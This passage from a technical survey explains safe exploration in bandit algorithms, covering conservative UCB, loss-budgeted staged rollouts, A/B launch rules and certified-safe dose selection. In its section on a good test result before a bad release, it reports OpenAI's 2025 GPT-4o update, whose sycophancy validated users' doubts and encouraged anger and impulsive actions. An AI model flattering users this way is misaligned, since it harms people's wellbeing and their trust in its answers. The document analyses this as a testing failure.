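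### Why totals are easier to guarantee than single actions

If each of 10,000 rounds is unsafe with probability 1%, independently of the others, the number of unsafe rounds is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The chance of 140 or more is roughly 0.00008, and the chance of none is 0.99^10,000, about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A guarantee of fewer than 140 unsafe rounds would therefore hold with very high probability, but a guarantee of none would almost certainly fail.

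Hoeffding's inequality gives a general version of this. If T independent costs all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their total exceeds its mean by more than √(T log(1/δ)/2) is at most δ. The mean usually grows in proportion to T, while this margin grows only in proportion to √T, so the margin shrinks relative to the mean as the run gets longer.

In a bandit problem the rounds are not independent, because the learner uses earlier outcomes to choose its next policy. A related result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, covers this case as long as the learner makes a new random draw in each round. Pacchiano and colleagues use it in their regret proof to limit the gap between the total reward their policies would produce on average and the total reward from the drawn actions.

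Limiting the mean cost of every policy also limits the total cost with high probability, with some slack. Suppose the document service keeps each policy's mean cost at or below 0.01 for 100,000 visits. With probability at least 99%, the average expected cost of the versions it shows is then below 0.0148. Over 10 million visits, the bound falls to about 0.0105.

A learner that makes one random draw for the whole run gets no such benefit, because it has no later draws to offset a bad one. A running total also benefits little at the start. Suppose an A/B test is allowed to lose 5% of the baseline's reward and sends 5% of visits to versions that earn nothing. Its expected total is always at the floor. But a single exploratory visit among the first 19 pushes the actual running total below the floor, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. A learner that has to stay above the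 floor from the first visit must therefore build up a reserve by using the baseline before it explores, as conservative bandit algorithms do.

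## Limits on the running total: conservative bandits and staged rollouts

Wu and colleagues treat this reserve as a budget. After t rounds, the budget is the total expected reward of the actions taken so far, minus the floor:

Zₜ = r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) − (1 − α) t r(a₀).

The learner stays within its limit as long as the budget never falls below zero. Each round with the baseline adds α r(a₀) to the budget, and any action that earns less than (1 − α) r(a₀) reduces it. The budget counts only expected rewards, so an unlucky round with the baseline doesn't reduce it.

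### How a learner pays for an experiment

The Conservative UCB algorithm extends a standard bandit algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB computes a confidence interval for each action's expected reward and takes the action with the highest upper bound. An action's upper bound can be the highest because its past rewards were high or because the learner has little data about it, so UCB explores without choosing actions at random.

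Conservative UCB checks the budget before following UCB's choice. In each round, it does the following:

1. It computes an interval for the expected reward of every new action. If the lower end is below zero, it uses zero, because expected rewards are never negative in this model.
2. It finds the action with the highest upper end.
3. It calculates the lowest budget compatible with the intervals if it takes this action now. To do so, it values every new action it has taken, and the one it is considering, at the lower end of the current interval.
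4. If this lowest budget is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The safety proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values in every round. When they do, the true budget is at least as large as the calculated one, so an action that passes the check cannot push the true budget below zero, and playing the baseline always adds to it.

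Suppose that α is 0.1 and the baseline's average reward is 0.5, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each baseline play adds 0.05 to the margin above the floor. An untried action might yield no reward, which would reduce the margin by 0.45. After m baseline plays, the calculated budget for trying such an action is 0.05m − 0.45. This reaches zero at m = 9, so the learner needs nine baseline plays before it can try one such action.

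That tenth play may still be the worst action available. If it earns nothing, the budget falls to zero and the learner still satisfies the constraint, but whoever arrived in round ten got the disastrous action. A smaller δ wouldn't delay this, because it widens the confidence intervals, and the lower end for an untried action is already zero.

In general, the algorithm must play the baseline (1 − α)/α times for each untried action it plays, so a limit on the running total allows a disastrous action once every 1/α steps. UCB also tries every untried action once before repeating any of them, because the confidence interval of an action without data has no upper bound. With α = 0.05, the document service would therefore show all 100 new versions within the first 2,000 visits. One visitor would be certain to get the faulty version, whereas in an A/B test this would depend on chance.

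Conservative UCB does better over a longer period because it returns less often to versions that perform badly. With δ = 0.01 and the simplest intervals that Wu and colleagues propose, about a dozen of the 100,000 visitors would get the faulty version, compared with about 50 in the 5% A/B test.

If losing one's documents counts as an expected reward of −79.2, as in the earlier example, trying a new version may reduce the learner's margin above the required total by 0.76 + 79.2, and the learner needs 1,999 baseline visits to build up that margin. Trying all 100 versions once would take 200,000 visits, and the long wait would not reduce the harm to the person who gets the faulty version.

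### What the limit costs in reward

The simplest way to respect the limit is to save the whole budget first, a method Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The learner uses the baseline until its reserve covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the entire run, then runs that algorithm without restriction. With K new actions and T rounds, this loss is roughly √(KT). The learner saves only α r(a₀) per round, so the saving phase lasts about √(KT)/(α r(a₀)) rounds, during which it may be missing out on a better action. With α = 0.1 and a baseline mean of 0.5, the limit multiplies the worst-case regret by about 20.

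Conservative UCB mixes saving and exploring, and its regret is at most of the order

√(TKL) + KL/(α r(a₀)),

where L is now a factor that grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is the usual bound for UCB without a safety limit, and the second is the price of the limit. If the run becomes 100 times longer, the first term grows about tenfold while the second hardly changes.

The regret added by the constraint doesn't grow with √T because the learner falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times. In the last round in which it does so, its calculated budget must have been too low, so the slack it had built up was less than the shortfall it had counted against new actions. UCB limits that shortfall, because it takes an action that earns Δ less than the best one at most 4L/Δ² + 1 times. Dividing the total shortfall by the slack gained per round, α r(a₀), gives the limit on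 baseline rounds.

A more detailed version of the bound shows which actions make the limit expensive. Let Δ₀ be the baseline's distance from the best action and Δᵢ that of new action i. The main part of the price is

(6L/(α r(a₀))) × Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

In the document service, Δ₀ is 0.05. A version that matches the current one adds 1 to the sum. The faulty version is disastrous but adds only 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06, because a few bad visits are enough to expose it. Most of the sum comes from harmless versions that are hard to distinguish from the best one.

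Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm that meets the limit, there is some set of expected rewards for which its regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 α r(a₀)) and √(KT)/7.2,

with rounded constants. Up to the logarithmic factor, this matches what Conservative UCB achieves.

The first expression arises because small differences take many plays to detect. Suppose every new action is either slightly better or slightly worse than the baseline, by an amount Δ. Telling which takes at least about 1/(4Δ²) plays of each action, and if all the actions are worse, the learner loses about K/(4Δ) in total on these plays. When Δ is K/(4αT r(a₀)), this loss equals everything the learner may lose in the whole run, so it cannot make enough plays to find out and stay within its limit. If one action is in fact better, the learner misses a gain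 of Δ per round, or K/(4α r(a₀)) over the whole run.

The proof assumes only that the *expected* total reward is above the floor after the *final* round. A company that dropped the high-probability requirement and stopped checking the total along the way could therefore improve the worst-case rate by at most the logarithmic factor. With four new actions, 10,000 rounds and a baseline mean of 0.5, the α term in the lower bound is the larger one only when α is below about 0.6%. Above that, the bound does not depend on how much loss the company accepts.

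This result has nothing to do with disasters, though. The hard cases in the proof are actions that differ slightly from the baseline.

The same is true of the simulations, in which the baseline had a mean of 0.5, one new action had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB did almost as well as unrestricted UCB in long runs, and having to learn the baseline's mean made little difference. An algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS, which controls the total only at the end of the run, had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds. Even the worst actions earned only 0.05 less than the floor per round, so we can learn little from these results about what happens when one of the actions is dangerous.

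Wu and colleagues also study a harder setting, in which the new actions' rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. With their algorithm for this setting, the safety constraint adds regret proportional to 1/(α r(a₀))² instead of 1/(α r(a₀)). They leave open whether this is unavoidable.

### Why the learner uses the baseline too much

Conservative UCB can play the baseline for much longer than the limit requires. Take α = 0.1 and a baseline mean of 0.5 again, and suppose one of four new actions has a true mean of 0.6. With δ = 0.01 and the simplest confidence intervals, the lower confidence bound for this action passes the required 0.45 only after about 2,600 plays. Until then the algorithm counts each play of it as a loss, although each one adds 0.15 to the budget on average.

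Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested how much this matters by simulating a version that is given its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of UCB without a limit, so nearly all the extra regret came from uncertainty about the remaining budget rather than from the limit itself.

Their algorithm therefore adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a margin for noise, instead of valuing past actions at the lower ends of their intervals. If the action UCB ranks highest fails the budget check, the algorithm also tries the most promising action that passes, and resorts to the baseline only if none does. They generated 70 random problems with ten actions and reported the one in which the new algorithm had the smallest advantage. Over a million rounds with α = 0.05, the new way of calculating the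 running total alone cut regret by 43%, the wider choice of actions alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

A learner that is also unsure what the baseline earns can be too cautious. Suppose a new action is identical to the baseline, but the learner knows only that each earns between 0.4 and 0.6 a round. If it assumes the worst about each separately, it compares 0.4 with 90% of 0.6 and concludes that the action could fall short of 90% of the baseline by 0.14 a round. Because the two earn the same, the action actually exceeds that level by at least 0.04 a round.

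Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, avoids this by estimating the difference between the two actions directly. In simulations with 200 rounds, this cut the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%. Revaluing all earlier decisions whenever new data arrived cut it to 0.5%, or to 12.1% when the learner's earlier data covered only the baseline, as it would at a company that had never tried anything else. No version with a safety check broke the limit in any run, while an unrestricted learner broke it in 16.4% of runs in one setting.

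These are large improvements for a company that wants to learn quickly within a fixed budget, but they don't make disastrous actions less likely. A learner that wastes less of its budget can try untested actions sooner, and the guarantee still covers only the sum of expected rewards.

Garcelon and colleagues also relax the limit so that it applies only at regular checkpoints, for example when a manager reviews the figures every few days. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall below the limit as long as it can recover by using the baseline until the next one. With α = 0.1, a baseline mean of 0.5 and a checkpoint every 100 rounds, it can start with ten untried actions. Even if all ten earn nothing, using the baseline for the remaining 90 rounds is just enough to meet the limit. The further apart the checkpoints are, the closer the regret comes to that of an unrestricted learner. If the manager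 may check without warning, the learner has to follow the original rule.

The protection a limit gives also depends on what the running total counts. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that shows people two items and sees only which one they prefer. The total counts only the better item in each pair, so a pair with one excellent item and one terrible item counts as excellent. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage allowance with a fixed one, under which the expected loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. By contrast, a 10% allowance lets a learner with a baseline mean of 0.5 lose 50,000 over a million rounds. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses "conservative" for a limit on each action instead of on a total. Every action must earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward,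 regardless of how much earlier actions earned.

### Staged rollouts with a loss budget

A staged release can follow a fixed schedule, such as the seven-day one that Apple's App Store offers. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, propose setting the size of each stage from the data instead, under a limit on the total loss.

At each stage of a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Each user's loss is how much worse they did with the new version than they would have done with the old one, and the total loss is the sum over everyone who got the new version. The company has to estimate this total because each user gets only one version. It chooses a budget B and a probability δ in advance and requires the total loss to stay below B with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the conservative bandit's budget,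 B applies to a loss that includes the noise in users' actual outcomes.

To divide the risk among the stages, Li and colleagues give each stage t its own probability δₜ. This is the largest permitted chance that the budget runs out during that stage, given that some was left before it. The chance of still having budget left after the stage is then at least 1 − δₜ times the chance before it. Over the whole release it is at least

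(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…,

and the company picks the values so that this product is no smaller than 1 − δ. With ten equal stages and δ = 5%, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.51%. The company can also keep some of the risk or the budget for later stages, which helps if engineers expect to fix the new version along the way.

The method then sets how many users get the new version. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing the company's beliefs about both versions before the test, and updates it with the results so far to get a posterior. It uses the posterior to predict the total loss if m more people get the new version. It then takes the largest m for which the predicted chance of exhausting the budget is at most δₜ, but never more than half of the users. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, finding m only requires solving a quadratic equation.

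In one of the paper's set-ups, each stage has 500 users, B is 500, and the prior is very vague. The formula allows 13 people to get the new version in the first stage. If these 13 do worse than the others by an average of 1 unit each, the second stage can still include about 140 people, because the loss is small compared with the remaining budget. If they do better by 1 unit, the second stage includes the maximum of 250.

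Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 ten-stage releases for each of several kinds of outcome, with a permitted risk of 5%. When the new version's average effect stayed constant, the budget ran out in 1.2% to 1.5% of releases, even when outcomes could take only two values or had somewhat heavier tails than a bell curve. But when the effect worsened by 1 unit at every stage, the budget ran out in 18.28% of releases. The method predicts the next stage from the average of the earlier ones, so it reacts too slowly to a steady decline. Such a decline is plausible, for instance if a fault gets worse as more people use the new version.

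They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group statistics. A schedule that held back part of the budget for later roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen without an explicit budget. This suggests that the method gives sensible schedules for ordinary updates, though the individual outcomes were simulated.

The formula can allow too much risk when disasters are rare. Suppose a new version has no effect on 999 users out of 1,000 but causes the other user a loss of 1,000 units, twice the budget. The first 13 users will almost certainly be fine. If they show no difference from the others, the formula allows 206 more in the second stage. By then 219 people have used the new version, and the chance that at least one has suffered the loss is about 20%, four times the permitted risk for the whole release. The theory assumes that past averages and variances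 are a good guide to the next stage, but here they aren't until someone has suffered the loss.

Even when the method works as intended, B limits only the total loss. A total of 500 units can mean that 500 people each lose 1 or that one person loses 500.

### How companies decide what to launch

Many companies run an A/B test and then check whether it found significant harm, without setting a loss budget. According to Alcain and colleagues, when a change shouldn't affect users' experience, most testing platforms treat it as safe if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. The researchers criticise this rule because it treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that the change is harmless.

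If a company blocks a change only when the 95% interval for its effect lies entirely below zero, a team that wants its change approved has a reason to collect less data. Suppose that in a small test, a metric falls by an estimated 3%, with a standard error of 2%. The interval runs from a drop of 6.9% to a gain of 0.9%, so it contains zero and the company launches. Now suppose that in a very large test, the metric falls by an estimated 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.04%. The interval lies entirely below zero, so the company blocks a change that does almost no damage.

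The expected-loss rule that Alcain and colleagues propose reverses both decisions. It blocks the first change, whose expected loss of about 3.1% is far above their 1% threshold, and passes the second, whose expected loss is 0.1%. The usual statistical alternative, a non-inferiority test, would also catch the first case, because it requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated margin. But the margins are typically so small that the test needs very many users, and Alcain and colleagues report that practitioners often give up on it and return to checking for zero.

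All these rules are used to decide whether a change should go to everyone after the test, and they don't protect the people who took part in it.

Companies have also begun to let AI systems run the tests. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou whose AI agents propose changes to the recommendation algorithm, write the code and launch the experiments. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. The agents can alter only approved settings, and each change first goes to a small part of the traffic, where monitoring can stop it.

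The system also monitors guardrail metrics, which an experiment is not supposed to damage. A fall in one of them doesn't automatically block a change, because the system combines several business objectives into a single score. Severe deterioration blocks the change, while moderate deterioration sends it for review, where a large enough gain on another measure can still justify the harm. The developers chose this design because random fluctuations in single metrics would otherwise stop many good changes.

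A test can favour the wrong version even with plenty of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers A/B tests that compare two learning algorithms. One of them might always recommend whatever has done best so far. On its own, this algorithm can get stuck on a poor choice because it never explores. During a test, however, both algorithms usually learn from the same pool of data, so it benefits from the other's exploration without incurring the losses that exploring causes, and it looks better. Once the company gives it all the traffic, exploration stops and performance drops.

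The proposed remedy uses a staged rollout as a check. The company gradually sends more traffic to the apparent winner and watches the average result over all users. If this average falls as the winner's share rises, the apparent winner is probably the wrong algorithm.

### A good test result before a bad release

In April 2025 OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, all in aggregate. Its results and most of the company's other evaluations were favourable. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the positive signals from users.

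The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI says can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI does not estimate how many of them were harmed, so the case is better evidence about the test than about the amount of harm.

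Averaging approval across all the users in the test hid the problem, because the average goes up if someone likes an answer that encouraged their anger. A slower rollout with a loss budget wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had measured losses in the same ratings. The company would have needed a measure of the harm itself, or someone with the authority to act on the testers' unease. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

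## Limits on every action: certifying an action before taking it

A loss budget, like an A/B test, lets good results pay for bad ones. A stage-wise constraint doesn't, because it applies separately to every action the learner takes. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

c(aₜ) ≤ τ in every round t = 1, …, T.

The actions' expected costs are unknown in advance, so the learner has to certify each action before taking it. To certify an action, the learner uses the data it already has to show that the action's expected cost is within the limit.

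The limit applies to expected costs, so it can also cap the probability of a failure, as Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) note in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*. If the cost is 1 when something fails and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure. With τ = 0.01, the document service could then show everyone a version that deletes all of a visitor's work in one visit out of 100.

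### How LC-LUCB chooses an action

Pacchiano and colleagues add a certification step to UCB and call the result LC-LUCB ("Linear Constraint Linear UCB"). The learner must know one safe action x₀, with an expected cost c₀ below τ, because otherwise it would have no way to meet the limit in the first round.

Each action x is a vector, a list of numbers such as the doses of several drugs. The expected cost is linear in these numbers. With two drugs, it is μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the doses and μ₁ and μ₂ are the drugs' unknown toxicities. The expected reward has the same form, with unknown effects θ₁ and θ₂. This linearity lets the learner draw conclusions about untried doses.

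In each round, LC-LUCB does the following:

1. It estimates the toxicities and effects from all the data so far by regularised least squares. This method looks for the values that give the smallest squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values so that the answer is well defined even when there are few data.
2. It builds a confidence set around each of the two estimates.
3. For every action, it computes the highest cost that any toxicities in the confidence set would produce.
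4. It keeps only the actions whose highest plausible cost is at most τ. These form the certified safe set.
5. From this set it takes the action with the highest plausible reward, then records the reward and cost that result.

To write this as formulas, let xₛ be the action in round s and Cₛ the cost the learner observed. The estimate of the toxicities before round t is

μ̂ₜ = Gₜ⁻¹(C₁x₁ + … + Cₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁), with Gₜ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ᵀ.

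Here λ sets the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Gₜ grows with every action, and it grows most in the directions the learner has explored most. The confidence set contains every μ for which

√((μ − μ̂ₜ)ᵀ Gₜ (μ − μ̂ₜ)) ≤ βₜ, where βₜ = R√(d log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ.

R measures the size of the noise and d is the number of entries in an action vector. L and S are upper bounds on the lengths of the action vectors and of the unknown parameter vectors. The learner has to know R, L and S in advance. The highest plausible cost of an action x is then

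⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ + βₜ√(xᵀGₜ⁻¹x).

The first term is the estimated cost. The second is a margin for error, which is large for actions unlike those the learner has already tried. LC-LUCB makes the margin a little smaller by using the known cost of x₀ instead of estimating it. Using the known cost also keeps x₀ in the certified set, so the learner always has a permitted action. If the learner doesn't know c₀ exactly, it can repeat x₀ for a while to measure how far c₀ is below the limit.

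The highest plausible reward has the same form, but with a margin that is wider by a factor of

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where r₀ is the expected reward of x₀. UCB normally works because the plausible reward of the action it picks is at least as high as the true reward of the best action. With a safety limit this can fail, since the best permitted action may not be certified yet. Pacchiano and colleagues consider a blend of that action and x₀ that the learner can just about certify. The blend earns less than the best action, but the wider margin makes up the difference, so the usual argument works again. In practice, the wider margin makes the learner favour certified actions it knows little about. It cannot make the learner less safe, because LC-LUCB looks only at costs when it certifies actions.

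### A dose trial

Suppose doctors are testing a drug at doses between 0 (no treatment) and 1 (the full dose). The expected toxicity of a dose x is μx, and the limit τ is 0.3. The doctors know from laboratory work that μ is at most 1. Its true value is 0.5, so every dose up to 0.6 is safe, but they don't know this.

Before the first patient, the doctors can certify doses up to 0.3, which would be safe even if μ were 1. They give this dose to 25 patients. Each patient's measured toxicity varies around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.1, so dividing the average by 0.3 gives an estimate of μ with a standard deviation of

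0.1/(0.3 × √25) ≈ 0.067.

If the estimate is 0.5 and the doctors allow for an error of two standard deviations, the highest plausible μ is about 0.633. The largest dose they can certify is therefore 0.3/0.633, or about 0.47. After 100 patients at a dose of 0.3, the standard deviation is half as large and the largest certified dose is about 0.53.

Suppose u is the highest plausible toxicity and the true toxicity μ is no higher than u. A dose of τ/u is then safe because its expected toxic effect, μτ/u, is at most τ. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) uses the same calculation for a trial that looks for the most effective of several drugs. Its algorithm gives each drug at its largest certified dose, recalculates that dose after every batch of patients, and makes each batch large enough to halve the error. It drops a drug once the highest plausible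 effect of that drug at a safe dose is below what another drug is certain to achieve, so it needn't find the exact safe limit of a drug that can't be the most effective.

Using the largest certified dose also speeds up learning, because toxicity is larger at higher doses while the noise stays the same. If the doctors raise the dose to 0.47 after the first 25 patients, they can certify about 0.55 after 100 patients in total, instead of 0.53. If the drug's effect grows with the dose, LC-LUCB also chooses the largest certified dose, because that dose has the highest plausible reward.

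The two-standard-deviation interval is a simplification that suits a single check after a fixed number of patients. LC-LUCB may recalculate the limit after every patient, so it needs an interval that is right every time. The table compares the two intervals, using the formula for βₜ with δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. It assumes that every patient receives a dose of 0.3 and that the estimate stays at 0.5.

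| Patients so far | Largest certified dose, simplified interval | Largest certified dose, LC-LUCB's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

With the full formula, the doctors need a little over 100 patients to certify the dose that the simplified interval allowed after 25.

In a real trial the estimate would not be exactly 0.5, and an estimate that is too low could lead the doctors to certify a dose that violates the limit. In this model, larger violations are less likely. Suppose the estimate after 25 patients is 0.3, three standard deviations too low. With the simplified interval, the doctors would then certify doses up to 0.69. The expected toxicity of that dose is about 0.35, slightly above the limit. To certify the full dose, they would need an estimate below 0.167, five standard deviations too low, and the chance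 of that is about one in 3.5 million.

### Why one event covers every round

If the doctors recalculate a two-standard-deviation interval after every patient and the trial runs long enough, the interval will almost certainly miss the true μ at some point. Each check has only a small chance of failing, but the number of checks keeps growing. The doctors also choose each dose based on earlier results, so the measurements are not independent.

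LC-LUCB avoids both problems by using a result from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which proves that a suitably wide confidence set contains the true parameters in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

One way to understand the proof is to imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets, before each measurement, on whether the noise will push the result up or down. The noise averages zero whatever dose the doctors choose, so with suitably sized bets, the gambler's fortune never grows on average. The gambler splits the coin among many betting plans, each of which wins if the noise follows a particular pattern. If the estimate ends up far from the truth, the noise must have followed one of these patterns, and the plan that bet on it must have won a lot of money.

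Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make the confidence set just wide enough that the truth can lie outside it only if the gambler's fortune exceeds 1/δ. If the gambler stops in the first round in which the fortune exceeds 1/δ, and plays forever if it never does, the average final fortune is still at most one coin. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever exceeds 1/δ is therefore at most δ, and so is the chance that the confidence set ever fails to contain the truth.

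Let E be the event that the confidence sets are right in every round. When E occurs, the true cost of an action is at most its highest plausible cost, so every certified action is safe, no matter how many actions the learner considers or how it chooses among them.

Wang and colleagues instead get a guarantee for the whole trial by dividing δ among the drugs and the batches of patients, giving each later batch a smaller share. This is simpler to prove, but it works because their algorithm recalculates doses only between batches.

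Simulations add little to these proofs. Pacchiano and colleagues ran LC-LUCB with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and report that it satisfied the constraint, but their graphs show costs averaged over 10 runs, which could easily hide a single unsafe action. Wang and colleagues report more relevant evidence: none of the algorithms they compared ever gave an unsafe dose. But they averaged only 10 runs in one experiment and 20 in the other, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 0.05%, and the confidence sets are probably wide enough to make failures much rarer than δ.

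### Certifying a policy instead of an action

Under the relaxed limit of Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner draws each action from a policy πₜ, and only the policy's mean cost has to stay within the limit:

Σ πₜ(x) c(x) ≤ τ in every round t.

Their algorithm for this version, OPLB ("Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit"), follows the same steps as LC-LUCB but applies them to policies. It computes each policy's mean action, which in the dose trial is the average dose, and certifies the policy if the highest plausible cost of that action is at most τ. It then picks the certified policy with the highest plausible reward and draws the patient's dose from it.

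Before treating the first patient, OPLB can certify any policy with an average dose of up to 0.3. One such policy gives the full dose to 30% of patients and nothing to the rest. The first patient could therefore receive the full dose, which has an expected toxicity of 0.5, well above the limit. LC-LUCB could give anyone that dose only after an extremely unlikely error.

OPLB might also give everyone a dose of 0.3. It judges policies only by their mean action, so the two policies get exactly the same score, and the algorithm contains no rule for preferring the safer one. If the trial offered only the full dose or no treatment, however, there would be no milder alternative. For two separate actions whose highest plausible costs u₀ and u₁ lie on either side of the limit, Pacchiano and colleagues show that the best mixture gives the more costly action a share of

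(τ − u₀)/(u₁ − u₀).

With u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1 and τ = 0.3, this is again 30%.

Under OPLB, more data can increase the number of patients who receive too high a dose. When μ is 0.5, a policy that gives the full dose to 60% of patients has a mean cost of exactly 0.3, so OPLB can certify it once μ is known. Under LC-LUCB, better data raise the dose towards 0.6 but not above it.

Patients who receive the full dose also provide more information. On average, seven or eight of the first 25 patients would get the full dose, and the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 0.037 instead of 0.067. But the relaxed limit gives no direct gain in reward if the effect is proportional to the dose, because 100 patients on a dose of 0.3 then benefit as much in total as 30 on the full dose. It gives a direct gain when there is no intermediate option, as with two unrelated versions of a website.

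Like the original limit, the relaxed one holds only with probability at least 1 − δ, because OPLB relies on the same event E as LC-LUCB. If E fails, even the average can exceed the limit. For example, if the learner wrongly concludes that μ is at most 0.4, it can give the full dose to 75% of patients, which makes the mean toxicity 0.375.

### Earlier algorithms and a recent successor

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) had already proposed Safe-LUCB, a two-phase algorithm for this kind of problem. In the first phase, the learner picks at random from the actions that are safe for every parameter value initially considered possible. In the dose trial, these are the doses up to 0.3. In the second phase, it builds confidence sets, certifies actions and takes the most promising of them, much as LC-LUCB does.

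The best permitted action may not be certified. LC-LUCB solves this problem with its wider reward margin, while the random phase in Safe-LUCB is meant to gather enough data to certify that action before the second phase begins. How long this takes depends on how far the action's cost lies below the limit. Amani and colleagues call this distance the "safety gap", a term that Pacchiano and colleagues use for τ − c₀, the distance between the *known* safe action's cost and the limit. In the dose trial, if a higher dose always works better, the best permitted dose is 0.6 and its cost lies exactly on the limit. Some margin for error would then remain however long the random phase lasted, so the learner could not count on certifying that dose. Safe-LUCB still works in such cases, but with a weaker guarantee on regret.

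The two algorithms also use different data. A learner using LC-LUCB observes a noisy cost after every action. In the model of Amani and colleagues, the learner observes only the loss it is trying to minimise, and has to infer safety from a known relationship between loss and safety. If that relationship were wrong, the learner would have no safety measurements to reveal the mistake.

Khezeli and Bitar, in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, limit the reward instead of a separate cost. The expected reward of every action must stay above a floor b, which lies below the baseline's known reward b₀. Their algorithm, SEGE ("Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation"), explores by blending a safe action x with a random one u:

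(1 − ρ)x + ρu.

SEGE gives every patient a mixture of, say, 95% of the usual treatment and 5% of the new one. The formula for an A/B test looks similar, but a test with a 5% exploratory share gives 5% of people the new treatment in full. If the expected rewards of any two actions differ by at most D, the mixture's expected reward is at most ρD below that of x. The learner can therefore explore safely from the start as long as ρ is no larger than (b₀ − b)/D.

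As data accumulate, SEGE looks for an action whose lowest plausible reward is at least b₀. When it finds one, it blends from that action instead of the baseline, and so moves towards better actions. It also computes the action with the highest estimated reward, and takes it without blending if that action's lowest plausible reward is at least b and the learner has collected enough information in every direction. LC-LUCB has no such random element, because it explores by choosing uncertain actions within the certified set.

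Khezeli and Bitar tested SEGE in 250 simulated runs with a baseline reward of 2.24 and a floor at 80% of that. The random action made up 22.4% of each blend. Expected rewards stayed above the floor in every run. A conservative bandit algorithm that limited only the running total took actions below the floor early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first, but its growth slowed as SEGE learned more.

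Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025) extend this approach in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* to a network of learners, such as several recommendation systems that share information. As in SEGE, the learners blend the baseline with random exploration until they have enough data. They then choose the most promising action from a certified safe set, as in LC-LUCB. All the learners take the same action in each round, and its expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

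Afsharrad and colleagues justify this limit as a way to avoid recommendations that users would intensely dislike in any single round. But the reward in their constraint is an average over all the learners in the network. Suppose ten systems each earn 0.5 with the baseline and α is 0.1, so the floor is 0.45. An action that earns 0.5 in nine of the systems and nothing in the tenth has an average reward of exactly 0.45. The learners can certify it once they have enough data to be certain of that average, even though every user of the tenth system gets a worthless recommendation.

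## What must be known before an untested action can be certified

LC-LUCB can certify a dose that no patient has received because it assumes that toxicity is proportional to the dose. No similar relationship links the 100 versions of the document service. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when actions are unrelated, playing the safe one gives no information about the cost of the others. The learner would therefore have to try a version to find out whether it satisfies the safety constraint.

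### The problem with unrelated actions

Suppose the service has its current version and one new version. The new version is either sound, with an expected reward of 0.85 and the same expected cost as the current version, 0.001, or faulty, with an expected cost of 0.9. Until the learner shows someone the new version, all its data come from the current version and follow the same distribution in both cases. So whatever rule the learner uses, the probability p that it ever shows the new version is the same in both cases.

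If the version is faulty, showing it once breaks the limit, so a learner that guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ must have p ≤ δ. But then p is also at most δ when the version is sound. With δ = 0.01, the learner misses the better version in at least 99% of runs, and its average regret over 100,000 visits is at least 0.99 × 5,000 = 4,950 finished tasks. Collecting more data on the current version doesn't help.

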